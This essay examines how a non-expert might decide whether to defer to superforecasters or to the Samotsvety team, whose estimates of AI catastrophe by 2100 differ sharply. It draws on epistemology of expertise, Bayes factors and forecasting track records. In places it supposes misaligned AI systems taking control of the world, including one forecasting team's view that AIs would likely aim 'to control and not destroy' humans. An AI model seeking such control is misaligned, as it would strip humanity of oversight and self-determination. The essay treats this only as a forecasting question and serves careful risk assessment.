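# Choosing which skilled forecasters to defer to when they disagree on AI risk

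## Two skilled groups, two very different estimates

Forecasters with strong track records disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with exceptional accuracy on earlier questions) gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In September of that year, Samotsvety, a small team whose members also have excellent records, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, would take over by 2100.

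The economist Tim Harford wrote in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that "P(doom)", shorthand for the probability of doom, is "suddenly mainstream". Estimates still differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites both a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an expert figure of 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

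Suppose someone wants a number to plan by but can't assess the arguments about AI risk, which take patience and some knowledge of machine learning and military logistics to follow. Even people who can follow them disagree. One natural response is to defer, which means adopting someone else's probability because of who they are, without judging their arguments. Most people treat weather forecasts this way. On AI risk, two groups of very good forecasters have given estimates that differ by a factor of 66, so the obvious rule of deferring to the best forecasters doesn't produce a single number.

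The Brier score is a fairly standard measure of who is best at forecasting. It is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose two people forecast the same ten events, and nine of them happen. The first person gave every event 90%, so she scores 0.01 on each of the nine that happened and 0.81 on the one that didn't, for an average of 0.09. The second person gave every event 60% and averages 0.18. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

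But nobody can compute the score until the outcome is known. For a question about 2100, that means waiting until 2100, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compute it. So forecasters' skill has only been measured on other questions. Superforecasters earned the title through top accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments, or later on its successor's platform, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within a year or so.

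### The tournament and the team

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others were domain experts, who had specialist knowledge of a subject such as AI but not necessarily a scored forecasting record. Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and explained their reasoning in writing. They could win money for accuracy and for persuasive rationales. For outcomes too distant to score, the institute rewarded them for predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

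Few people were persuaded to change their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians that people usually quote. (Her text counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so those two totals are probably the wrong way round.)

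Samotsvety is a much smaller group. Its founders began by forecasting as a team on INFER, a public forecasting platform, and then invited others, mainly for their records on such platforms. A few members are also superforecasters, so the two groups overlap slightly. In September 2022, eleven members answered five questions about AI, three of them at the request of the FTX Foundation, a charitable funder. For each question, Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers and combined the rest with the geometric mean of odds, which averages the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. The members had no time to write up their reasons. The result also depends somewhat on who took part. Five members had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, before joining, and their combined estimate for takeover was 14%, compared with 25% for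 the full group.

A third set of numbers comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can sign up and forecast. One of its questions, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024), uses the XPT's extinction threshold. The crowd's answer has been 1% (74 forecasters) and 2% (76 forecasters). The 1% figure dates from about November 2025 and appears alongside will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), on which 142 forecasters gave 1.8%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do any work a person can.

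| Forecasters | Event | Deadline | Estimate | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | AI causes extinction or cuts population below 5,000 | 2100 | 0.38% | 88 | October 2022 |
| XPT AI experts | Same | 2100 | 3% | 29 | October 2022 |
| XPT superforecasters | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | 88 | October 2022 |
| XPT AI experts | Same | 2100 | 12% | 30 | October 2022 |
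| XPT superforecasters | Human extinction, given AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 78 | Survey after the XPT |
| Samotsvety | Misaligned AI takeover, barring an earlier catastrophe | 2100 | 25% (range 3–91.5%) | 11 | September 2022 |
| Samotsvety | Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | None given | 38% (range 4–98%) | 11 | September 2022 |
| Metaculus users | AI cuts population below 5,000 | 2100 | 1% | 74 | About November 2025 |

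### What each number is a probability of

The XPT's thresholds are high. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so probably neither would have counted as a catastrophe under the five-year rule. The threshold for extinction is much higher, and a disaster that left 10,000 people alive on remote islands would not meet it.

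Many of the arguments that XPT teams gave for low numbers were reasons to doubt that AI would kill every last person. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Other teams doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down people in such remote places. Those are good reasons to give extinction a low probability, but they have almost no bearing on whether AI could seize control of the world from the people who now run it.

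A takeover differs from both XPT outcomes. AI systems could take control and leave nearly everyone alive. They could also, without taking control, help start a nuclear war that killed a billion people. One XPT team argued that if AIs involved themselves in human affairs, "it would likely be to control and not destroy", since humans might be useful to them. Someone who believed that could answer 0.1% to the XPT's extinction question and 20% to Samotsvety's takeover question without contradiction.

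Samotsvety's second question is broader still, covering any existential catastrophe that AI causes, including those without a misaligned takeover. Existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The question has no end date and assumes that someone builds AGI by 2070.

The 25% estimate is also conditional on no catastrophe happening before the arrival of "APS" AI, meaning advanced systems that plan and understand their strategic position, but this condition has little effect. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at about 9%. Even if any such catastrophe came before APS AI and permanently stopped AI development, removing the condition would lower the estimate only to about 23%.

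### How much of the gap the definitions explain

The headline comparison sets a 25% estimate for takeover against the superforecasters' 0.38% for near-total extinction, a pairing that makes the gap look about as large as possible. The superforecasters' estimate for mass death is 2.13%, and using it reduces the ratio from 66 to about 12. Takeover and mass death are still different outcomes, but mass death is plausibly closer than extinction to what most people picture when they imagine losing a struggle with AI.

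The survey after the tournament allows a second comparison. It included a question about extinction given AGI by 2070, with AGI defined in almost the same words as in Samotsvety's question: AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world as profoundly as such AI would. The superforecasters who responded gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Without the condition, the same people gave 0.225% by 2100, less than a quarter of their conditional estimate.

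We can infer something from that jump about what they expected from AI. If one person held both median views, her overall probability of extinction would be at least 1% times her probability of AGI by 2070. For that overall probability to be 0.225%, her probability of AGI by 2070 could be at most 22.5%. This is only a rough guide, because a group's medians don't have to fit together this way. Samotsvety gave 32% to AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. So some of the gap between the unconditional numbers comes from a disagreement about whether very powerful AI is coming this century, which rewording the questions wouldn't remove.

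Even a deliberately generous adjustment leaves a gap. Multiplying the superforecasters' 2.13% for mass death by the same factor of 4.4, to condition it on AGI, gives a bit over 9%. Samotsvety's 38% for existential catastrophe is about 4 times that. The multiplier is probably too big, since AI well short of AGI could contribute to a war or a pandemic. But the 9% also leaves out takeovers in which few people die, which would raise the figure, and the XPT had no question about those.

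The Metaculus numbers show how far the wording can move a forecast:

- On Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%...* (2018), which counts a fall within any five-year span, 413 forecasters gave 35%.
- On a question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, 468 forecasters gave 25% that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI. Multiplying the two gives roughly 9% for an AI catastrophe, well above the XPT superforecasters and not far below the AI experts.
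- Another question in the *Ragnarök* series (2019) drew an answer of 45%, from 241 forecasters, that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. That brings the figure down to about 4%.
- Yet 1,700 forecasters gave only 1% to extinction from any cause on jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017).

These estimates are not strictly inconsistent, because a loss of 95% would leave some 400 million people alive, far from extinction. But Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022) splits the risk by AGI's arrival date, and its answers range from 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, through 28% for the 2030s, to 15% for 2060 to 2099. A single website therefore has numbers close to both the superforecasters' and Samotsvety's. Differences in definition need not explain the whole spread, because different people answer each question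 and nobody makes them reconcile their answers. Forecasters also face no penalty for wrongly betting against extinction, since nobody would survive to score the forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a cleaner test by asking a group of skeptics and a group of worried forecasters the same questions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that their estimates of existential catastrophe still differed by about 20 percentage points, although their medians for a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years were 30% and 40%. The definition and time horizon clearly matter a great deal, but they do not eliminate the disagreement.

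Differences in definition probably explain most of the 66-fold ratio but much less of the gap in percentage points. If the XPT superforecasters had answered Samotsvety's takeover question in 2022, an answer of 2% or 5% would have been unsurprising, but 25% would have been very surprising.

### What deference has to choose between

For some decisions, it hardly matters which group one defers to. When Hadshar and the institute asked XPT participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, despite their low probabilities. The choice matters more for a government deciding whether to accept large economic costs to slow AI development, because estimates of 0.38% and 25% could easily lead it to opposite policies.

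Forecasters within each group also disagree. Samotsvety's most skeptical member put the probability of AI takeover at 3%, and its most worried member put it at 91.5%. In odds, these estimates differ by a factor of about 350, while the two groups' headline estimates differ by a factor of about 90, though extremes naturally spread further than averages. Deferring to Samotsvety therefore means trusting its method of averaging as well as its forecasters.

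The member who compiled Samotsvety's forecasts also published a personal ranking of whom to defer to on AI risk. The top spot goes to individuals with great judgment who have spent a very long time on the subject, followed by Samotsvety's aggregate and then a superforecaster aggregate, though the member admits bias about those two. AI experts with good judgment who haven't spent long on the question come fourth, the placement the member is least sure of. The member gives Metaculus little weight because anyone can join and the incentives favor shallow forecasts on many questions. The list is reasonable, but it rests largely on personal experience of the people involved, which an outsider lacks.

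Samotsvety puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070, at 38%. The XPT superforecasters' answers to related questions suggest a much lower probability for the same event, probably in the single digits. Can someone who cannot judge the arguments use the rule "defer to the most skilled" to choose between these estimates, relying only on evidence about the forecasters that they could check?

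## What could tell a non-expert which group to trust

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman studied a general version of this question. A novice hears two experts contradict each other. She either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to judge the experts by them. Goldman compares her to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. The question is whether a novice can make similar checks on people whose expertise is intellectual.

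### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five places to look:

- the arguments that the experts exchange
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", meaning people who judge experts, including the appraisals behind degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

The experts' arguments give a non-expert only limited help. Much of what experts say to each other is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true or how well it supports the conclusion. She can still notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman counts this as indirect, inconclusive evidence that the first has greater expertise, but warns that polish can create the same impression. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic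 and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who lack debating skill. The XPT teams wrote out their reasons and Samotsvety did not, but a novice who marked Samotsvety down for this would mostly be penalizing its members for being busy.

A novice who relies on credentials or other appraisals still has to know which appraisers to trust. The title of superforecaster is one such credential, and the Samotsvety member's personal ranking of whom to defer to is one in a looser sense. Anyone unsure about Samotsvety's judgment should be about as unsure about that ranking.

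Interests and biases are often easier to check. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. In the AI case, a novice who suspects that effective altruism has made Samotsvety too worried could replace the group's 25% with the 14% from the five members who came from outside the movement's core. That is still 37 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, though the two figures are for different events. The movement also may not have made anyone's estimate worse, because people may join it after studying the arguments about AI and finding them convincing. Levy points out that in persistent disputes each side tends to accuse the other of bias, and that working out whose incentives do more damage takes knowledge of the field.

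Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice can grade an expert's past answers without sharing the expertise, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time may be obvious to anyone later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, would see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will know. Somebody who repeatedly gets such things right in advance must have information or a method that other people lack, and a novice can establish this without learning the method. Luck is an especially poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands.

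Whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 is a single yes-or-no question, so even its answer would be weak evidence of who had reasoned well. For now, forecasters have records only on other questions. In Levy's example of the difficulty, new brake pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic can replace brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. A Brier score is much easier to interpret than most expert records, but someone still has to decide whether a good score on elections and wars is any evidence of accuracy about AI takeover.

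### When extra agreement adds something

Eighty-eight superforecasters answered the XPT's AI questions and eleven people answered Samotsvety's, but the larger number alone doesn't show a novice which group to trust. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Likewise, a rumor is no more credible after a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same source.

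He backs this up with a calculation that uses a quantity now usually called the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of the true claims in her field that she considers and 20% of the false ones. Her endorsement of a claim then has a Bayes factor of 4 in favor of its being true. Adding other people who endorse it has very different effects:

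- An equally good expert who reaches the same view separately multiplies the factor by 4 again, to 16.
- A follower who always agrees with her multiplies it by 1, which leaves it at 4.
- A follower who agrees with her only 40% of the time, whether she is right or wrong, also leaves it at 4.
- A colleague who studies her reasons, and then agrees with 90% of her true claims but only 60% of her false ones, multiplies it by 1.5, to 6.

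The second person only has to be more likely to agree with the first when she is right than when she is wrong, so complete independence isn't necessary.

Coady (2006) replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes a related objection, which Barnett discusses in *Belief Dependence* using the case of a student who copies an exam answer from a classmate. If the student first considered whether the classmate was good at logic, the copying is some evidence that she is. That seems right, but Goldman's formula can accommodate it. A person who vets his sources is more likely to copy a right answer than a wrong one, so his agreement adds a little evidence.

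Barnett defends the idea that an opinion adds nothing if it depends completely on another, by which he means that learning the other would let you predict it with certainty. He imagines that Dawn determines the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people use the chickens' strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should still think the odds are even, because the millions are all using the same method.

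Neither AI group is that uniform, but a count of 88 against 11 plainly overstates the superforecasters' advantage. Team discussion and reciprocal scoring gave the superforecasters reasons to converge, and Samotsvety's founders chose whom to invite. An outsider would find it hard to judge how much to discount each group. Scientists rely on each other all the time for good reasons, as Levy notes, and telling healthy reliance from herding usually takes detailed knowledge of the field.

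### Equal weight

Suppose the novice concludes from all this that the two groups are about equally reliable. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that equally reliable judges deserve equal weight. In his main example, you watch a horse race with a friend who you think is as good at judging races as you are. You think Horse A won and your friend thinks Horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, you could be just as confident after every later disagreement. After enough races, you would be extremely confident that you were the better judge, without ever having checked a result. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that you should be 50% confident.

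The same argument applies to an outsider listening to two groups of forecasters. If she leaned toward the superforecasters whenever they disagreed with Samotsvety, and then counted each disagreement as a probable Samotsvety error, she would be making up a track record from her own leaning without checking any outcomes.

Elga counts two judges as equally reliable if, should they disagree about this particular question, each would be equally likely to be right, given the circumstances of the disagreement and setting aside one's own reasoning about the question. This is narrower than being equal in general intelligence or good sense. The circumstances can matter a great deal, as in an example Elga takes from David Christensen, where two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one calculates a share of $28 while the other gets $280. Someone who finds her friend's answer insane may favor her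 own, because before doing the sum she would have expected to be right in that sort of case. In *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, Bogardus supports equal weight but considers Elga's treatment of apparent counterexamples inadequate.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, rejects equal weight. If two people have the same evidence and only one has evaluated it correctly, equal weight ignores that difference. It can also make an unreasonable belief look reasonable, because it counts only the spread of opinion. Kelly thinks people should respond to everything they know, including the original evidence. This objection is serious for an AI researcher who has read the arguments and disagrees with a colleague, but much weaker for a novice, who can't evaluate the original evidence and has only facts about the forecasters to go on.

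The novice can't use equal weight to work out which groups are equals, however. Elga says he has no substantive answer to how one should rate an advisor, and calls the question huge and specific to each domain. He also discusses Ann and Beth, friends with opposed politics who disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly every related issue, so she doesn't count Beth as an equal on this one. If Ann sets those issues aside, she may be left with no definite opinion of Beth's reliability. She might still rate Beth's mathematics and film criticism highly, but those ratings matter only if skill in those fields predicts skill in ethics.

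A novice may well be in that position on AI. She has no reason to prefer the superforecasters or Samotsvety, but that isn't the same as having a reason to think them equally likely to be right. Elga's argument for 50% applies only if she has such a reason. (It also doesn't settle which number to plan by, since there are several ways to average two estimates.)

### Fields where it takes an expert to recognize one

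*Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* argues that novices have no way to rate experts in some fields, which Nguyen calls cognitive islands. A field is an island if it has no test of expertise that outsiders can understand and no connection to another field that has one. Aeronautical engineering is not an island, since anyone can see that planes rarely fall out of the sky. Particle physics is not one either, because although most people couldn't follow a test of it, nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen's most likely examples of real islands are morality and aesthetics. A person with bad moral judgment, for example, will tend to find bad moral advice convincing.

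This leads to what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. People on an island have to choose advisors using their own abilities in the field. If those abilities are poor, they choose poor advisors, who then confirm their mistakes. This can happen even to perfectly conscientious people. Elga's example of Ann shows how it might start. Someone already convinced that powerful AI is decades away will rate Samotsvety lower for its views on timing, then defer to the superforecasters and become more confident in their original view. Someone with the opposite view will do the reverse. Nguyen also thinks people on an island can't agree on a public credential for experts, because those with different starting views will rank the same experts differently.

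Nguyen argues that non-experts can sometimes identify experts, because most people are partly competent. He is replying to the philosopher Michael Cholbi, who had argued that expert moral advice is useless because only experts can identify experts, and they don't need the advice. A student whose advisor keeps producing arguments that the student later recognizes as better than her own has good reason to think the advisor knows more. This kind of evidence helps a reader who can follow some of the debate about AI, but not a complete novice.

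Nguyen also allows that isolation comes in degrees, and suggests the term "cognitive swamp" for fields such as high finance, where tests exist but outsiders struggle to use them. Forecasting AI catastrophe looks more like a swamp than an island. Some forecasts about AI resolve within a few years, and anyone can compute Brier scores for them, but it is hard to tell how well those scores predict the accuracy of forecasts for 2100.

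Levy doubts that novices can judge such links. He argues that applying any of Goldman's criteria to an ongoing dispute requires expertise, including about how far skill in one domain transfers to another. In his view, people mostly use the criteria to extend trust they already have, for instance from a university they respect to someone who works there. People who start out trusting the wrong institutions can check credentials just as carefully and end up worse off.

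A novice probably can't use these criteria to prove that one side deserves her trust, but she doesn't need proof to choose between them. Even if she is bad at judging the link between past scores and AI forecasts, her judgment is weak evidence that can break a tie, but only if it is at least a little better than chance.

### A test for evidence about forecasters

Goldman's calculation about agreement suggests a test for any fact about the two groups. Take a fact E, such as a difference in their scores, and compute

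The Bayes factor for a piece of evidence E is the probability of E if the low estimate is nearer the truth, divided by the probability of E if the high estimate is nearer the truth.

"The truth" here has to mean the probability a very good judge would have reached from the available evidence, since the catastrophe itself will either happen or not. A novice who starts with even odds multiplies them by the factor. A factor of 9 would make her 90% confident that the low estimate is nearer the truth, a factor of 1/9 would make her 90% confident that the high one is, and a factor of 1 would leave her at even odds.

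Many impressive facts about forecasters have a factor close to 1, so they barely favor either group. For example, both groups contain people with excellent records. Some facts also overlap. Forecasters earn the title of superforecaster through accuracy, so a novice who counts both the title and the scores behind it counts the same evidence twice.

A difference in skill passes the test only if the skill carries over to the disputed question. Suppose one group has outscored the other on geopolitical questions. If skill at those questions is unrelated to skill at AI risk, it was just as likely to outscore its rival whichever group is closer to the truth about AI. The two probabilities in the fraction are then equal, so the factor is 1, however large the difference in scores.

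To use invented numbers, suppose a novice thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that skill at geopolitical forecasting carries over to AI. If it does, suppose there is a 70% chance that the group nearer the truth on AI would also have the better geopolitical scores, and a 30% chance that its rival would. The better scores would then favor the group that earned them by a factor of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. If the skill doesn't carry over, both chances are 50%. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 55% and 45%, a factor of about 1.2. If the novice started at even odds, she should now be 55% confident that the group with the better scores is nearer the truth on AI.

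The group with the worse scores on one-year questions could be the more trustworthy one on AI risk. A forecaster can do well on such questions partly by assuming that things will stay roughly as they are, and that assumption might make their forecasts of unprecedented change less accurate.

### What uneventful years show

Perhaps the novice could wait. Each year without a catastrophe is slightly more probable on the superforecasters' low estimate than on the high one, so it should count in their favor. The Bayes factor measures how much it should count.

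We can treat 25% and 0.38% as rival estimates of the chance of a single catastrophe, ignoring the difference between takeover and extinction, and assume that the risk is the same each year from 2022 to 2100. The high estimate then implies a risk of about 0.37% a year, and the low estimate about 0.005%. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is about 98.5% on the high estimate and 99.98% on the low one. The second probability is about 1.015 times the first, which would move a novice from 50% confidence in the low estimate to 50.4%. After 28 years without a catastrophe, in 2050, the ratio would be about 1.11 and her confidence 52.5%.

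A constant hazard is unrealistic because the danger presumably depends on how capable AI systems are. The table compares it with two other patterns, applying each to both estimates without changing their totals for 2100.

| Years without a catastrophe | Constant hazard | Hazard doubles every ten years | All the hazard falls in 2030–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (to 2026) | 1.015 | 1.0004 | 1 |
| 28 (to 2050) | 1.11 | 1.008 | 1.33 |
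| 78 (to 2100) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If the hazard rises with capability, safe early years are even weaker evidence about which group to trust than the constant-hazard calculation suggests, because both groups would have expected them. Safe later years are stronger evidence, especially if capability rises quickly. Samotsvety's timing is between these cases. If takeover risk builds up in proportion to its AGI forecasts (32% within 20 years, 73% by 2100), 20 uneventful years would shift the odds between the groups by a factor of about 1.12, compared with 1.08 under a constant hazard.

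Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would favor the low estimate by a factor of at most about 1.33, because even the high estimate gives a 75% chance of no catastrophe by then. A catastrophe would favor the high estimate by a factor of about 66, but it would come too late to help a novice decide which group to trust.

Years without a catastrophe would be stronger evidence if AGI had already arrived. Given AGI by 2070, the two groups' estimates are 38% and 1%. If we again ignore the difference between the events, a long, safe period after AGI would favor the superforecasters by a factor of at most about 1.6, enough to raise a novice's confidence in them from 50% to 62%.

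## First comparison: credentials and general forecasting records

An outsider who can't follow the arguments about AI can still check how each group earned its reputation. Both earned it through scored forecasts, mostly of events no more than about a year away, and both did very well. It is much harder to tell whether either group did better.

### How each group earned its reputation

The Good Judgment Project moved its top performers into elite teams each year and called them superforecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes performance margins from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-led the project. Ordinary forecasters working in teams did about 10% better than the crowd's combined forecast, prediction markets did about 20% better than those teams, and superforecaster teams did 15% to 30% better than the markets. These percentages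 are apparently reductions in Brier score, where lower is better. Compounded, they put the superforecaster teams' scores at roughly 50% to 61% of the crowd's.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, still awards the superforecaster title. Its head, Warren Hatch, writes that it only considers candidates who have forecast at least 100 questions on its public site, Good Judgment Open (*The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*). The XPT may have applied the title more loosely. One participant complained in an anonymous online comment that the organizers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, but a single comment is weak evidence.

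Samotsvety's founders, Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, became known for their forecasting on INFER, where many questions concerned near-term technology. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists their team's relative Brier scores, which compare forecasters with others on the site (more negative is better). The team came first in 2020 with −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up, and first again in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up.

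Twelve Samotsvety members also list their scores on Good Judgment Open. Their Brier scores are between 63% and 82% of the median on the questions they answered, with an average of 73%. The superforecasters' scores are better, at 50% to 61%, but those are for teams, and in Tetlock's figures teams beat individuals by 23% on average. Reducing Samotsvety's 73% by 23% gives 56%, in the middle of the superforecaster range. The match is partly a coincidence, since the two baselines differ and people choose which questions to answer on Good Judgment Open. Still, these numbers are not evidence of a big difference in skill in either direction.

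The groups also overlap, despite their very different AI estimates. Eight of the sixteen people on Samotsvety's page have the superforecaster title, including four of the eleven who answered the AI questions in 2022 (some may have earned it later). Among the twelve with Good Judgment Open scores, the eight superforecasters and the other four both average 73% of the median, so the title doesn't predict better scores in this small group.

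None of this experience closely resembles making a forecast for 2100. Sempere himself writes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that excellent forecasters and superforecasters have "an imperfect fit for long-term questions".

### Results on the same questions

The most useful evidence would be a few hundred questions that both groups answered at the same time. Lifland has said he would be excited to see such a contest, but nobody seems to have run one. There are only scraps:

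- **INFER.** Lifland reports that he, Sempere and Yagudin held three of the top four places on the leaderboard and that no superforecaster did better. In 2021 their team also far outscored INFER's "Pro Forecasters", who had −0.267.
- **Ukraine.** Some weeks before Russia's 2022 invasion, superforecasters gave an 84% chance of no invasion and Lifland gave 55%. On that question he scored 0.30 and they scored 0.71.
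- **Covid.** During the Delta wave, superforecasters gave a 14% chance that a seven-day measure of cases would rise above 140,000, and 2% that it would rise above 210,000. It peaked at about 150,000. Lifland had suspected in advance that they were overconfident.

The INFER result is the best of these, but it's hard to interpret. A score of −3.259 is too large to be an average per question, because a Brier score never exceeds 2. It must be a total, so part of it could come from answering more questions. The Pro Forecasters, whom several Samotsvety members have since joined, are also a different group from the XPT's superforecasters.

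Lifland picked the other two examples himself. He estimates that he had looked at the superforecasters' public dashboard on perhaps 25 to 50 days, with about five forecasts up at a time, so he had many forecasts to choose from. He calls the Covid case weak evidence, and the outcome that the superforecasters gave a 2% chance didn't happen.

A superforecaster who joined the discussion agreed that superforecasters sometimes don't try their hardest, because they have little incentive to research every question deeply. If that explains their misses, the same problem may not apply to the XPT, which gave them four months and offered prize money.

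These results lean slightly toward Samotsvety, but there are far too few of them to rank the groups.

### How much luck there is in a forecasting contest

Even a well-run forecasting tournament can fail to identify the most accurate forecasters. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 yes-or-no questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant missed the true probability by the same amount on every question, too high or too low at random. Across contestants, this error ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

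In a large forecasting contest, luck can put less accurate forecasters ahead of a perfect one. Suppose 100 events each have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster answers 50% each time and gets a total squared error of exactly 25. A worse forecaster who answers 40% or 60% at random can expect a total of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, so she has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With 300 contestants, some of the less accurate ones will be lucky enough to score around 23, better than the perfect forecaster's 25.

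The result depends on how accurate the best contestants are. When Aldous made everyone in his model less accurate, so that even the best missed by 5 to 15 points, the better forecasters won more often, though still less often than intuition suggests. The model also gives luck a large role because it treats everyone's errors as independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

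Repeated success is much harder to attribute to luck than a single success. The superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years, over hundreds of questions, and Samotsvety's founders won on INFER twice. Samotsvety's fourth place on Insight Prediction, a small prediction market, is weaker evidence of skill because it came from one large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine, according to the team's own page.

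Someone choosing between two groups needs to know how often the better of two forecasters wins, rather than who wins among 300. In the same model, a forecaster who misses by 10 points beats one who misses by 15 about 78% of the time over 100 questions. If an outsider knew that the two differed by this much but not which was better, a win would have a Bayes factor of 0.78 ÷ 0.22, or about 3.5, in favor of the winner being better. With 400 questions, the better forecaster would win about 94% of the time (on a normal approximation), and the factor would be about 15.

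But that only concerns skill at the kind of question in the contest. Suppose again that this skill has a one-in-four chance of carrying over to AI risk, and assume generously that, if it does, the better group is certain to be nearer the truth. A win over 100 questions would then raise a novice's confidence in the winner's AI estimate from 50% to 57%, and a win over 400 questions would raise it to 61%. Even if she knew which group was better at general forecasting, her confidence could only reach 62.5%. Finding out whether the skill carries over would help much more than running a longer contest.

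### The reasons people give for trusting each group

Lifland, the Samotsvety member who compiled the group's forecasts, ranked its aggregate just above one from superforecasters. He put careful individual thinkers first, such as Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who have written long reports on AI timelines and AI risk. He gives surveys of AI experts little weight because he thinks most experts don't see it as their job to think about what very powerful AI would do.

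Apart from the bias Lifland admits to, his ranking partly sorts people by how worried they are, because it gives heavy weight to time spent thinking about AI risk, and people who find AI alarming are more likely to spend years thinking about it. (Lifland's own estimate for takeover by 2100 was 35%, compared with the group's 25%.) People who spent years on the subject may also have learned a great deal, and a novice has no good way to separate the two effects.

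Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's AI results, was more neutral when a reader asked her about the gap. She said in the XPT superforecasters' favor that their sample was larger, that they had incentives for accuracy, and that the participants who best predicted their peers' forecasts gave the lowest estimates of AI risk. In Samotsvety's favor, she guessed that its members had spent longer on the question and had more technical expertise.

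**Sample size.** A larger group gives a more precise estimate of what that kind of forecaster thinks. Samotsvety's answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. As a rough estimate, if the members' log odds follow a bell curve, a different eleven people of the same kind could easily have produced anything from about 10% to 50%. Samotsvety's 25% is therefore quite imprecise, but even 10% is far above the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for mass death. Adding more people like Samotsvety's members probably wouldn't have closed the gap. If most superforecasters share an error, surveying more of them wouldn't correct it.

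The XPT offered prizes, while Samotsvety's members only filled in a survey. But the XPT spread its incentives over 59 questions, and the organizers asked participants to focus on at least 15. Some participants later described low-effort answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. On questions about 2100, the prizes could only reward participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

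Hadshar's guess about time spent is plausible. Samotsvety's members had discussed a long report on AI risk over several weekly meetings, although those short of time may have only skimmed it. XPT participants had months, but one superforecaster wrote that discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks and that he would have preferred to focus on the core disagreements. Nobody has published how many hours either group spent, so this favors Samotsvety slightly at best.

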